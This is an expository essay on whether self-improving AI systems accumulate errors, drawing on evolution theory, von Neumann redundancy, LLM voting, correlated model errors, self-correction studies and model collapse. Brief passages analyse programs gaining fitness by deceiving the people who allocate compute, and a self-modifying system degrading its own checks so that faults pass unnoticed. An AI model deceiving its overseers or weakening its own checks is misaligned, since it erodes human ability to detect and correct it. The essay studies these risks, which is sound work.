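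Harris proves that fitness converges to the best possible value under a condition he calls η-locking. The condition requires that every program produce a locked copy of itself with probability at least η, where η is a fixed number greater than zero. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original. With probability 1, its only successor is another locked copy with that fitness, and so on forever.

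Let f* be the upper limit on fitness among all programs that could ever descend from the first program. If η-locking holds and f* is finite and above zero, mean fitness converges to f*, and for any margin above zero, almost the whole population ends up with fitness within that margin of f*.

The proof compares growth rates. Unlocked programs lose at least a share η of their offspring to the locked group in each generation, so the unlocked group can multiply by at most (1 − η)f*. A locked line with fitness f multiplies by exactly f. Once a program's fitness exceeds (1 − η)f*, its locked copies grow faster than the unlocked group can. Among locked lines, the fittest grow fastest.

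The master sequence in Eigen's model survives only if σQ exceeds 1, and Q, the share of perfect copies, reduces its growth in every generation. Harris also considers a weaker condition, η-preservation, which requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees a program's descendants a long-run growth factor of only ηf, so η plays much the same role as Q.

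With locking, the factor η applies to a line only once, when the first locked copy appears. From then on, the line's growth factor is f. In Eigen's terms, Q is now 1 for the locked copies, so the condition for survival is that σ exceeds 1, regardless of the program's length.

For example, suppose η is 1% and a program has ten times the fitness of its rivals. Preservation guarantees its descendants only a tenth of the rivals' growth, which isn't enough to survive. With locking, 1% of its offspring are locked copies, and these multiply ten times as fast as the rivals. Even an advantage of 1% would be enough, because the locked copies would make up for their small start in about 460 generations.

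The result has several limits. One is that if fitness has no upper bound, a new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring vastly outnumber the existing locked copies. Most of those offspring could be useless. With η at 1%, almost 99% of the population could have zero fitness generation after generation, even while mean fitness grew without limit.

The theorem also requires a population. A system that keeps only one successor at each step and has a 1% chance of choosing a locked copy would get stuck after about 100 steps on average, at whatever fitness it had reached. Ordinary rollback avoids this because the stored copy stays in an archive while the working version continues to change.

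High fitness also does not mean that a program is good in any other sense. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving the people who allocate computing power, and the two evolve independently. Harris proves that under locking, the population maximises both. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, but programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

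### How often random changes do harm

Musso and Feverati's evolving Turing machines were extremely fragile. Their outputs depended on long chains of instructions, so altering one instruction could change everything after it. The limit on the machines' length depends on the assumption that nearly every change to a working instruction is harmful.

The limit also depends on how reliably the better machine wins. In the simulations, the winner of each contest always took the loser's place. Musso and Feverati also calculated what happens if it does so only with probability f and both machines survive otherwise. The best machines can then last only if harmful changes strike less than a share

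f/(1 + f)

of their copies in each generation. This is one half when f is 1 but only 9% when f is 0.1. Similarly, a self-modifying system whose tests favour the better version only slightly would tolerate few mistakes.

Ordinary software is less fragile. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, which had more than 150,000 lines in total, and then ran each program's tests. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed, and the most fragile program passed after 21.2% of changes. If we treat the changes that passed as harmless, Eigen's limit rises by a factor of about 1.6, from 230 letters to 364 in the usual example.

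Many changes to a program have no visible effect because the same program can be written in many ways. For example, a common sorting routine splits a list in two and sorts each half. Swapping the two sorting steps changes the order of the work but not the result.

However, a change can pass the tests and still be harmful, so some of the 36.8% may contain hidden defects. Schulte and colleagues found that the share depended only slightly on how thoroughly the tests covered the code, and they argue that programs with such changes often still do what their designers intended. But a test can run a line of code without detecting that its result is wrong.

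Some random changes even repaired bugs without anyone looking for them. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 altered versions that passed the existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one version also passed a new test that detected the planted bug. The experiment didn't measure how many of the 5,000 versions had acquired new bugs that no test covered.

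Random edits did more damage in a later experiment. Brownlee (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, reports that of 967 random edits to statements in Java code, only 91 (9%) passed all tests. Most of the others failed to compile, meaning that the computer could not translate the edited code into a runnable program. Of the 227 that did compile, 40% passed, close to the average that Schulte and colleagues found. So the compiler, a quick check that runs before any test, stopped most of the harmful edits.

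### How often directed changes do harm

Brownlee also had a language model suggest edits. When the prompt gave it little information, none of the edits passed the tests, often because they were not valid code. With more detailed prompts, more of the model's edits passed than random ones, but the largest gain in speed came from random edits, which saved 508 milliseconds, compared with 395 for the model's best.

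Language models have become far better at programming since then, and researchers now routinely use them in place of random mutation. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models rewrite whole programs or combine two programs from an archive. Ordinary software in the system keeps certain blocks of code unchanged, so those blocks no longer count towards the length at risk in Eigen's formula.

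No figure comparable to the 36.8% seems to exist for these newer models. The nearest recent evidence comes from the software-engineering agents that Rahman and colleagues studied, which would get about one step in 20 wrong in the long run. That rate is far below the 63% of random changes that broke a test in the 22 programs. But many of the agents' steps were probably not edits, and a wrong step doesn't necessarily damage the program.

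Directed edits also tend to be much larger than random ones. Suppose each of an agent's edits changes 200 lines and 10% of them break something. If errors occurred independently on each line, this would be about one harmful error per 1,900 lines. A random edit to a single statement breaks something more than half the time. The agent's rate of harmful errors per line changed would be more than a thousand times lower, but 10% of its edits would still do harm because each one changes so many lines.

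### Does discovery depend on luck?

Alexander Kruel, a critic of forecasts of runaway self-improvement, doubts that intelligence is far superior to evolution. In his forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he accepts that intelligence can pursue goals, plan ahead, cross gaps that stop evolution, run experiments and borrow other people's solutions. But he argues that both processes rely on "dumb luck" to find anything truly new, because nobody can aim at a discovery without knowing it exists.

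Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away. Self-improvement speeds up only if, with each increase in brightness, the beam's reach grows more than the distance to the next discovery. Kruel sees no reason to assume this happens.

Kruel's examples are weaker than his argument. He points out that evolution produced altruism, and that no aircraft can match the efficiency and agility of birds or insects. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce eagles, while engineers went from the first powered aeroplane to the Boeing 747 in under 70 years. A commenter objected to his comparison of how much an eagle and a cargo plane can lift, because small things are stronger for their weight whatever their design. He also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later comment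 points out that one now has.

Simonton's work better supports his main point. If people already know that an idea will be useful, they are applying knowledge, not discovering anything. The most original improvements may therefore be the ones a designer is least able to foresee. Designers would still have an advantage because they can test a lucky find quickly and store it exactly, but they would have to try many ideas that fail.

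This would make improvements rarer without making mistakes more common. In the break-even model, a system with a weak check could then start to decline, while one with reliable rollback would only wait longer for its next improvement. Kruel's argument is therefore a reason to expect slow progress, and it implies decline only where harmful changes are already getting through.

### When a designer repeats the same mistake

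Mutations are mostly small and usually occur independently in different genes, whereas a designer's mistakes can be large, and one misunderstanding can cause many of them. For example, a programmer who wrongly believes that a database stores times in London time may write 40 routines that all depend on this belief.

A mistaken belief that causes an error in the code can also cause one in its test. Suppose the code and the test each have a 1% chance of being wrong. Both will be wrong one time in 10,000 if the mistakes are independent, but as often as one time in 100 if the same misunderstanding causes both. The faulty code may then pass the faulty test.

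Some engineers have different teams write the same program independently, hoping that the versions won't fail together. Schulte and colleagues mention studies suggesting that these versions often do. They think randomly altered versions might fail more independently than versions written by people, which would give blind variation at least one advantage over design.

Language models seem to have this weakness too. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to keep altering small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain of programs had 300 changes, and the researchers accepted every valid program, good or bad. They compared the programs by structure, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, so each of those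 chains produced at most about 20 new structures.

Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs, which did not happen with random mutation. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt affected how quickly the repetition began but did not prevent it. Gurkan and colleagues studied a very small programming language and measured repetition, not harm, so their result doesn't show that language models make worse changes. But if a model keeps returning to the same designs, it probably repeats the same flaws too.

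Repetition also makes an archive less useful. By Fisher's rule, selection can raise mean fitness only as far as versions differ in fitness. Selection among a hundred nearly identical programs therefore achieves little, and all of them may have the same hidden defect. *ShinkaEvolve* deals with repetition by comparing each new program with the existing ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, a language model, the same kind of model that writes the programs, judges whether the new one is meaningfully different.

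### How far the evolutionary analogy reaches

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, examines a different use of the analogy. The AI risk researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would make AIs selfish. His argument relied on three conditions that are enough for natural selection to occur: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems can meet all three.

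Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are minimal, and that many things meet them without evolving as wild animals do. Mutations in dogs, for example, are as blind as those in wolves, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and many breeds are obedient and gentle. They conclude that guided selection matters even more than directed variation, and they expect self-improving AIs to select their successors with foresight.

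They also point out that useful features spread between AI systems that are not parent and offspring, as when one company copies another's method. This resembles recombination, since a good repair made in one system can reach many others. A faulty piece of shared code can spread the same way.

Boudry and Friederich's objections concern selfishness and apply only partly to the accumulation of errors. The arithmetic of mutational load doesn't require changes to be blind. If harmful changes enter at a steady rate and nothing removes them, they accumulate whether a copying error or an engineer caused them. But a designer with foresight can lower that rate and remove damage without relying on selection.

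Guided selection can also miss flaws that natural selection would act on. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that humans can select only for what they can see, while nature acts on "every internal organ". A breeder who chooses dogs for their coats will not notice a weak heart until it fails.

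## Can checking and error correction keep mistakes below any limit?

A breeder worried about weak hearts could ask three vets to examine every dog and accept the majority opinion. If the vets make mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong less often than any one of them. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, used the same idea to design machines more reliable than their parts.

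### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, deal with machines made of simple switches. Each switch gives the wrong output with probability ε every time it acts. Without correction, these errors gradually erase whatever the machine stores. If a loop of switches holds one yes-or-no answer and passes it round s times, the chance that the answer is still right is

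½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s.

With ε at 1%, this is 91% after ten rounds and 57% after 100, hardly better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority output. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³.

At η = 1% this is about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the error rate of a single copy. But the switch that counts the votes can fail too, so the final error can't fall below ε. If the machine votes again after every step of a long calculation, the error settles near ε + 3ε², as long as ε is less than one in six. Above that, the voting switches add more errors than they remove, and the output becomes random.

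The figure of one in six assumes that the three copies entering each vote would agree if there were no errors. Von Neumann could prove that triplication works for any circuit only if ε, the chance that a switch fails, is below 0.73%. Even then, the number of switches triples with each step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 10^76 switches. He estimated that this is more than the number of electrons in the universe.

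He avoided both problems by never letting a result depend on a single switch. His method, which he called multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. After every operation, extra switches compare wires within the bundle and push the share carrying a signal back towards 100% or 0%. This works if ε is below 1.07%, and the designer can then make the chance of failure as small as they like. For ε = 0.5%, his formula gives roughly these figures.

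| Wires per bundle | Chance that an operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10^18 |

This much redundancy was impractical in 1952. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. But adding 25% more wires to each bundle would have made the computer about 1,600 times as reliable.

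Under Eigen's limit, a sequence a million times longer must be copied a million times as accurately, whereas multiplexing can handle a calculation a million times longer with the same switches and only about 7,000 more wires per bundle. As long as the parts are good enough, the machine has no maximum size.

All of this depends on the parts failing independently. Von Neumann assumed this to simplify the mathematics and admitted that real failures depend on each other. If three voters are each wrong 1% of the time, but some of their errors have a common cause and affect all three at once, a majority vote can't correct those shared errors.

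| Part of the 1% that is shared | Error of three voters | Error of five voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| A tenth | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.51% | 0.50% |

Adding voters removes the independent errors but never the shared ones.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a spare third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone make a mistake within a few hundred moves.

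Meyerson and colleagues used a separate request to the model for each move. The request contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is wrong with probability e, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote goes wrong with probability

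e³ / (e³ + (1 − e)³).

If the model makes one error in 1,000 steps, the chance that voting picks a wrong answer at a given step is about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the system would make about 1,000 errors. The system with voting solved the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. As with von Neumann's bundles, the lead in votes that an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

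Several features of the task made this possible. The solution was already known. Each position has one correct next move, so correct answers match exactly and a program can count them. The position contains everything needed for the next step, so requests don't have to include the model's earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues found that including those answers can lead to further errors. The researchers could also measure the error rate on sample moves in advance and use it to choose the lead.

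Above all, the right answer was much more likely than any wrong one. Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises this to 77%.

Even here, some errors were correlated. In a trial of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. But over the full puzzle, the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than the one or two times expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Around one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong.

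They claim success only at carrying out a known plan, and leave finding the plan to future work.

### Why it is harder to vote on a design

A program that rewrites itself has to find the right design. Von Neumann's procedure begins by designing the circuit as if all its parts were perfect. Redundancy then protects the circuit against faulty parts, but not against mistakes in the design. If a program contains a bug, three copies of it will all give the same wrong answer.

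The vote would therefore have to be on proposals for the next version, and these rarely match. Two good rewrites of a routine may not have a line in common. Some edits have a single right answer, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs, and voting could make those almost free of errors. For the rest, a system could ask several judges a simpler question, such as whether a change breaks anything, and count the answers. It could also run separately written versions on the same data and compare their results. Both methods fail if all the judges miss the same problem or all the versions contain the same mistake.

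Von Neumann noticed a related danger in machines that feed their output back into themselves. If an error returns to the switch that made it, the machine may keep repeating it. He proposed shuffling the wires in each bundle so that errors would spread out and the majority could correct them. A self-modifying program has the same kind of loop because it runs code it wrote earlier. It would need checks whose errors don't come from that code.

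### When the voters share a flaw

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so using them as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

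Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since the answer key is probably wrong on a few questions and marks every good model wrong. But if the pattern is real, models will become less useful for checking each other's answers as they improve, even though each will be a better judge on its own.

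More recent work finds the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right 80% of the time, would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

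Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrates stronger models because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. A self-improving system that judged its successors this way would accept the faults they share with it and reject some real improvements.

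### Defects that tests cannot reach

Tests avoid some of these problems because their results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the program, but they cover only the cases that someone runs.

Suppose a system tests each new version on 1,000 random cases. The tests will almost certainly catch a defect that shows up in 1% of cases and miss one that shows up in one case in a million, but the rarer defect does little damage. Defects between these extremes do the most damage. One that shows up in one case in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing the tests. If a thousand changes each introduce a defect like this, about 370 get through, and together they cause errors in about 31% of cases.

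A system that runs the same 1,000 test cases on every version will never catch a defect that those cases missed the first time. If it draws new cases each time, it tests for every old defect again, and fewer than one in 20,000 would survive ten more rounds. Repeated testing with new cases therefore resembles natural selection, which also has many chances to remove the same mutation.

New cases don't help catch a defect that can't yet cause an error. Much early software stored years as two digits, which worked in every test with dates before 2000. A tester could have exposed the problem by setting the clock forward, but only if they thought to try it.

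Defects that do harm only in combination are hard to find because there are so many combinations. A program with 1,000 routines has about 500,000 pairs of routines and 166 million groups of three. Testing every pair may be feasible, but testing every group of three probably isn't. Each new routine adds about half a million more groups of three.

### When the check itself changes

In von Neumann's vote of three, the result can't be more reliable than the switch that counts the votes. In a self-modifying system, the check plays the same role as that switch, and the system may be able to rewrite the check.

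Suppose half of all proposed changes are harmful, the check misses 2% of them, and one in ten of the harmful changes it misses damages the check and doubles its miss rate. The first doubling takes 1,000 proposals on average. The second takes 500, because twice as many harmful changes now get through, and the third takes 250. After two doublings, or about 1,500 proposals, the miss rate is 8%. This is above the break-even rate of 7.4% in the earlier example, so the system begins to decline.

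This is easy to overlook, because a check that misses more faults also reports fewer, which can look like an improvement in the proposals. One remedy is to plant known faults and count how many the check misses. Of 200, about four would get past the original check and about 16 past the damaged one. This test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Someone outside the system would also have to plant the faults and count the results, or a later rewrite could damage the test too.

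A permanently fixed check has a different drawback, which is that it can't be used to distinguish better versions from worse ones once they all get full marks. Zhang and colleagues mention a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents, but only in limited periods so that the standard doesn't keep shifting. A more cautious rule would let a new check replace an old one only if it caught every fault the old one had caught. That would prevent known weaknesses from returning, though new ones could still appear.

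### What a proof covers

A formal proof can show that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. A small, fixed program can check the proof, so the checker need not grow with the system. The Gödel machine relies on proofs for this reason. According to Zhang and colleagues, the self-improving systems in use today rely on benchmark scores and statistical estimates instead of proofs.

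A proof can show that a program meets its requirement, but not that the requirement is right. Suppose a sorting routine is required only to produce output in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The requirement should also have said that the output must contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot in a short routine, but nobody knows how to write a complete requirement for translating well or giving sound medical advice.

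If the requirement stays fixed, all later versions share the same risk that it is wrong, and that risk doesn't grow with the number of versions. Some improvements can keep the same requirement. For example, a system could prove that its new version gives exactly the same outputs as the old one, only faster, although it would then keep all the old bugs too. But a new ability needs a new requirement, which could also be wrong, and this brings back the risk at each step that proof was meant to remove. If a system adds 1,000 requirements and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%.

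A proof about a program also assumes that the program's environment behaves as described. Redundancy can compensate for faulty hardware, but not for a false description of the environment.

### How well do AI systems find their own mistakes?

Most checks in current systems are far less strict than a proof, and often a model reviews its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted an error in either the user's message or the model's own answer and kept everything else the same. On average, 14 models that don't reason at length recovered from errors in their own answers about a third as often as from errors in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, recovered from its own about 59% as often as from the user's.

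The models could correct these errors but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting a mistake partway through an answer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a similar effect in ten leading models, which often rated an output more favourably when it appeared to be their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's.

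Presenting a model's own errors as the user's will probably fix only a small part of the problem. When Tsui did this, the models caught just 4% to 11% of the errors. A model can often recognise planted errors because it would not have made them itself, but it often lacks the knowledge to recognise its real errors, whoever seems to have made them.

Reviewing an answer can also spoil it. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 freely available models to revise their answers without any new information. Revision lowered the accuracy of 20 out of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 out of 28 on school mathematics and 9 out of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The change in accuracy is

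(share wrong at first × share of those repaired) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled).

On the reading questions, one large model repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones. The more accurate a system already is, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision makes it worse overall. The following table assumes that the system repairs 35% of its errors.

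| Accuracy before revision | Right answers it can spoil before revision does net harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 0.35% |

The same applies to a self-improving system. The better the system gets, the more damage a careless change can do, so a reviewer that was good enough at first may later approve changes that, on the whole, make it worse.

Models correct themselves much better when they can check their answers against something definite. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic problems that involved setting each variable in a long formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. It changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with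 up to 13% on harder general questions, which often had no such definite check.

Outside feedback has the same advantage. For example, failing tests exposed mistakes that Rahman and colleagues' software agents had overlooked. A program that rewrites its own code can run such tests, but there may be no equivalent test for changes to its goals or its way of judging evidence.

### What checking costs

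Checks also reject good changes. Tianzhu Zhang tested filters that looked at a model's first answer and decided whether to allow a revision. For one model, revising every answer to a reading question lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, but using the filter raised it to 86%. For another, revising every answer about cause and effect raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but the filter was overcautious and kept it at 56%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

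The break-even model can show the effect of adding checks. As before, one in ten proposed changes would raise competence by 5% and half would lower it by 10%. Suppose a change must pass every check, and each check, independently of the others, catches 80% of harmful changes and wrongly rejects 10% of helpful ones.

| Number of checks | Harmful changes missed | Helpful changes kept | Typical competence after 1,000 proposals, as a multiple of the start |
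|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 4% | 81% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 66% | 23 |
| 6 | 0.006% | 53% | 13 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 35% | 5 |

One check isn't enough, three or four are best, and more than that slow the system down without stopping it. With three checks, the system loses about 36% of its possible gains to mistakes and precautions. If helpful proposals were a hundred times rarer, seven checks would be best, and the loss would rise to about 54%. The system would still improve, but much more slowly, because there would be fewer improvements to find. As long as the checks stay independent, then, errors tend to reduce the system's gains rather than stop it from improving.

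Each check also takes time. Longer tasks need more votes at each step, but Meyerson and colleagues point out that these votes can run in parallel, so with enough computers the total time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But running checks in parallel doesn't shorten the wait for a defect that appears only after six months of use. The system has to wait six months, simulate that much use, or accept the risk.

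Adding checks helps less when they all share a blind spot. Suppose 1% of harmful changes get past every check for this reason. In the original example, the best result after 1,000 proposals falls from 23 times the starting competence to about 14. But if helpful proposals become rarer, the system stops improving once fewer than about one in 50 proposals would help, however many checks with the same blind spot it adds. To improve further, it would have to find a check without that blind spot or propose fewer harmful changes.

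## What have AI systems that train on or rewrite themselves shown?

Training a language model on an earlier model's unchecked writing is the closest thing in AI to copying with errors. Researchers have repeated this for several generations, and others have let coding agents rewrite their own code for 80 rounds or more.

### Models trained on their predecessors' output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then took each passage and predicted the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial collection of the same size. The next model learned from that collection and produced another, and so on.

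They tested each generation on real articles it had not seen and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. When later generations got none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. That was still far below the 115 the model scored before any fine-tuning, so the models did learn something useful from generated text. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

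The text itself deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model continued with some muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model's output was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. The models gradually lost the rarer kinds of text, and later generations also wrote passages that the original model would almost never have produced. Errors accumulated because each generation learned its predecessor's mistakes and added its own.

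Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose that each model learns exactly how common every case is among M texts and then generates M new texts for the next model. A case that makes up a share q of the texts is missing from the new sample with probability

(1 − q)^M.

With 1,000 texts per generation, a case that makes up one text in 1,000 has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single generation, compared with 0.004% for a case that makes up one text in 100. A lost case never comes back, because no later model trains on an example of it. The shares of the remaining cases keep changing randomly until only one case is left. The probability that a given case is the last one left equals its original share.

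Geneticists call this process drift. The losses are irreversible, as in Muller's ratchet, but here no case has an advantage, so drift doesn't have to overcome selection. Complete collapse takes a long time. With M texts, the chance that two randomly chosen ones differ falls by a fraction 1/M per generation, so with 1,000 texts it halves in about 690 generations. Rare cases disappear much sooner, which is why *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) describes model collapse as a threat to communities with little data of their own.

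### Keeping the original data

In the worst of these experiments, each model's output replaced all the earlier data, whereas new text on the internet mostly adds to what is already there. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared the effects of replacing the earlier data and adding to it. The researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write as many new stories as the original set contained. Test error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier stories.

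Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. To check, the researchers let the purely artificial dataset grow at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

The reason is easiest to see in a simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Every generation adds a new random error. If its data replace the old data, the new error has its full effect. If they join the old data, the second generation's batch is only half of the total, the third's is a third, and so on. The nth generation's error therefore has a weight of 1/n and adds 1/n² to the squared error. The total is

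1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds 1.64. The same series appeared earlier, when the risk of a fatal error fell with the square of the step number. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the error of a model trained on real data alone.

| Generations | Replacing data | Replacing with ever larger datasets | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
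| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

This process doesn't correct errors. The first generation's mistake keeps its full weight forever, and later mistakes do little harm only because a growing amount of older data dilutes them. Like rollback, keeping the original data preserves a good copy but doesn't improve on it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data.

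Accumulation also doesn't work equally well everywhere. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, the error still rose with accumulated data, although much more slowly than with replacement. The pictures continued to vary in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

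*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small share of artificial data does lasting harm, which seems to contradict the optimistic results. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Suppose you estimate the average weight of a loaf of bread, and 1% of your measurements come from a scale that reads 100 grams too high. Your estimate will be one gram too high, however many loaves you weigh. This error is bounded, so it isn't collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' standard, but it is by the stricter standard, because more data eventually stops improving the estimate. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also finds an error that more data can't remove when a model trains on a mixture of real and artificial data, but shows that training in two stages can avoid it.

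*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict, and concludes that several of the best-known scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. That seems right for the scenario in which developers discard all their real data. The conclusion is less reassuring for rare cases, which can disappear while average performance hardly changes. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore tries to forecast when a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen minimum, rather than whether the whole model will collapse.

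The largest experiment covers only one generation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights on mixtures of web text and text from another model. The artificial text was either rephrased web pages or newly written textbook chapters. Models trained only on rephrased pages did about as well as models trained on web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster when there was plenty of data. Models trained on only textbooks, or on two-thirds textbooks, did notably worse.

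A likely reason is that a rephrased page still contains what its human author knew, while a generated textbook contains only what the model had learned. A single generation shows how much damage one round of copying does, and that the damage depends heavily on how much of the original each copy preserves. It can't show whether errors accumulate or get corrected over later generations.

### Filtering with an outside check

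Developers usually discard the worst of a model's output before training on it, which introduces selection. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), models trained on a verified part of the generated data can do much better than models trained on unverified data, and in some settings better than models trained on the full human-written dataset.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when the verifier is slightly wrong. In their mathematical model, a verifier accepts or rejects each generated example based on its own estimate of the truth. Each round of retraining on the accepted examples moves the trained model closer to that estimate, and in the long run the model converges to it. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the final result.

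Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, the verifier's estimate is 101 and the model's first estimate is 97. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between model and verifier, the model's estimate is 98.4 after two rounds and 99.95 after six. It then passes the true value and moves towards 101, so the model's error falls from 3 to almost zero and then rises towards 1.

Experiments agreed with the theory. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. The pictures became much worse without a verifier, but improved quickly and then levelled off when a verifier kept only the most realistic 10% for each digit. On a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, the best result was 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Weaker verifiers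 produced smaller gains, which stopped early or reversed.

A small language model trained only on the best eighth of its own news summaries also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without this filter, its score fluctuated around the starting level for 15 rounds but did not collapse.

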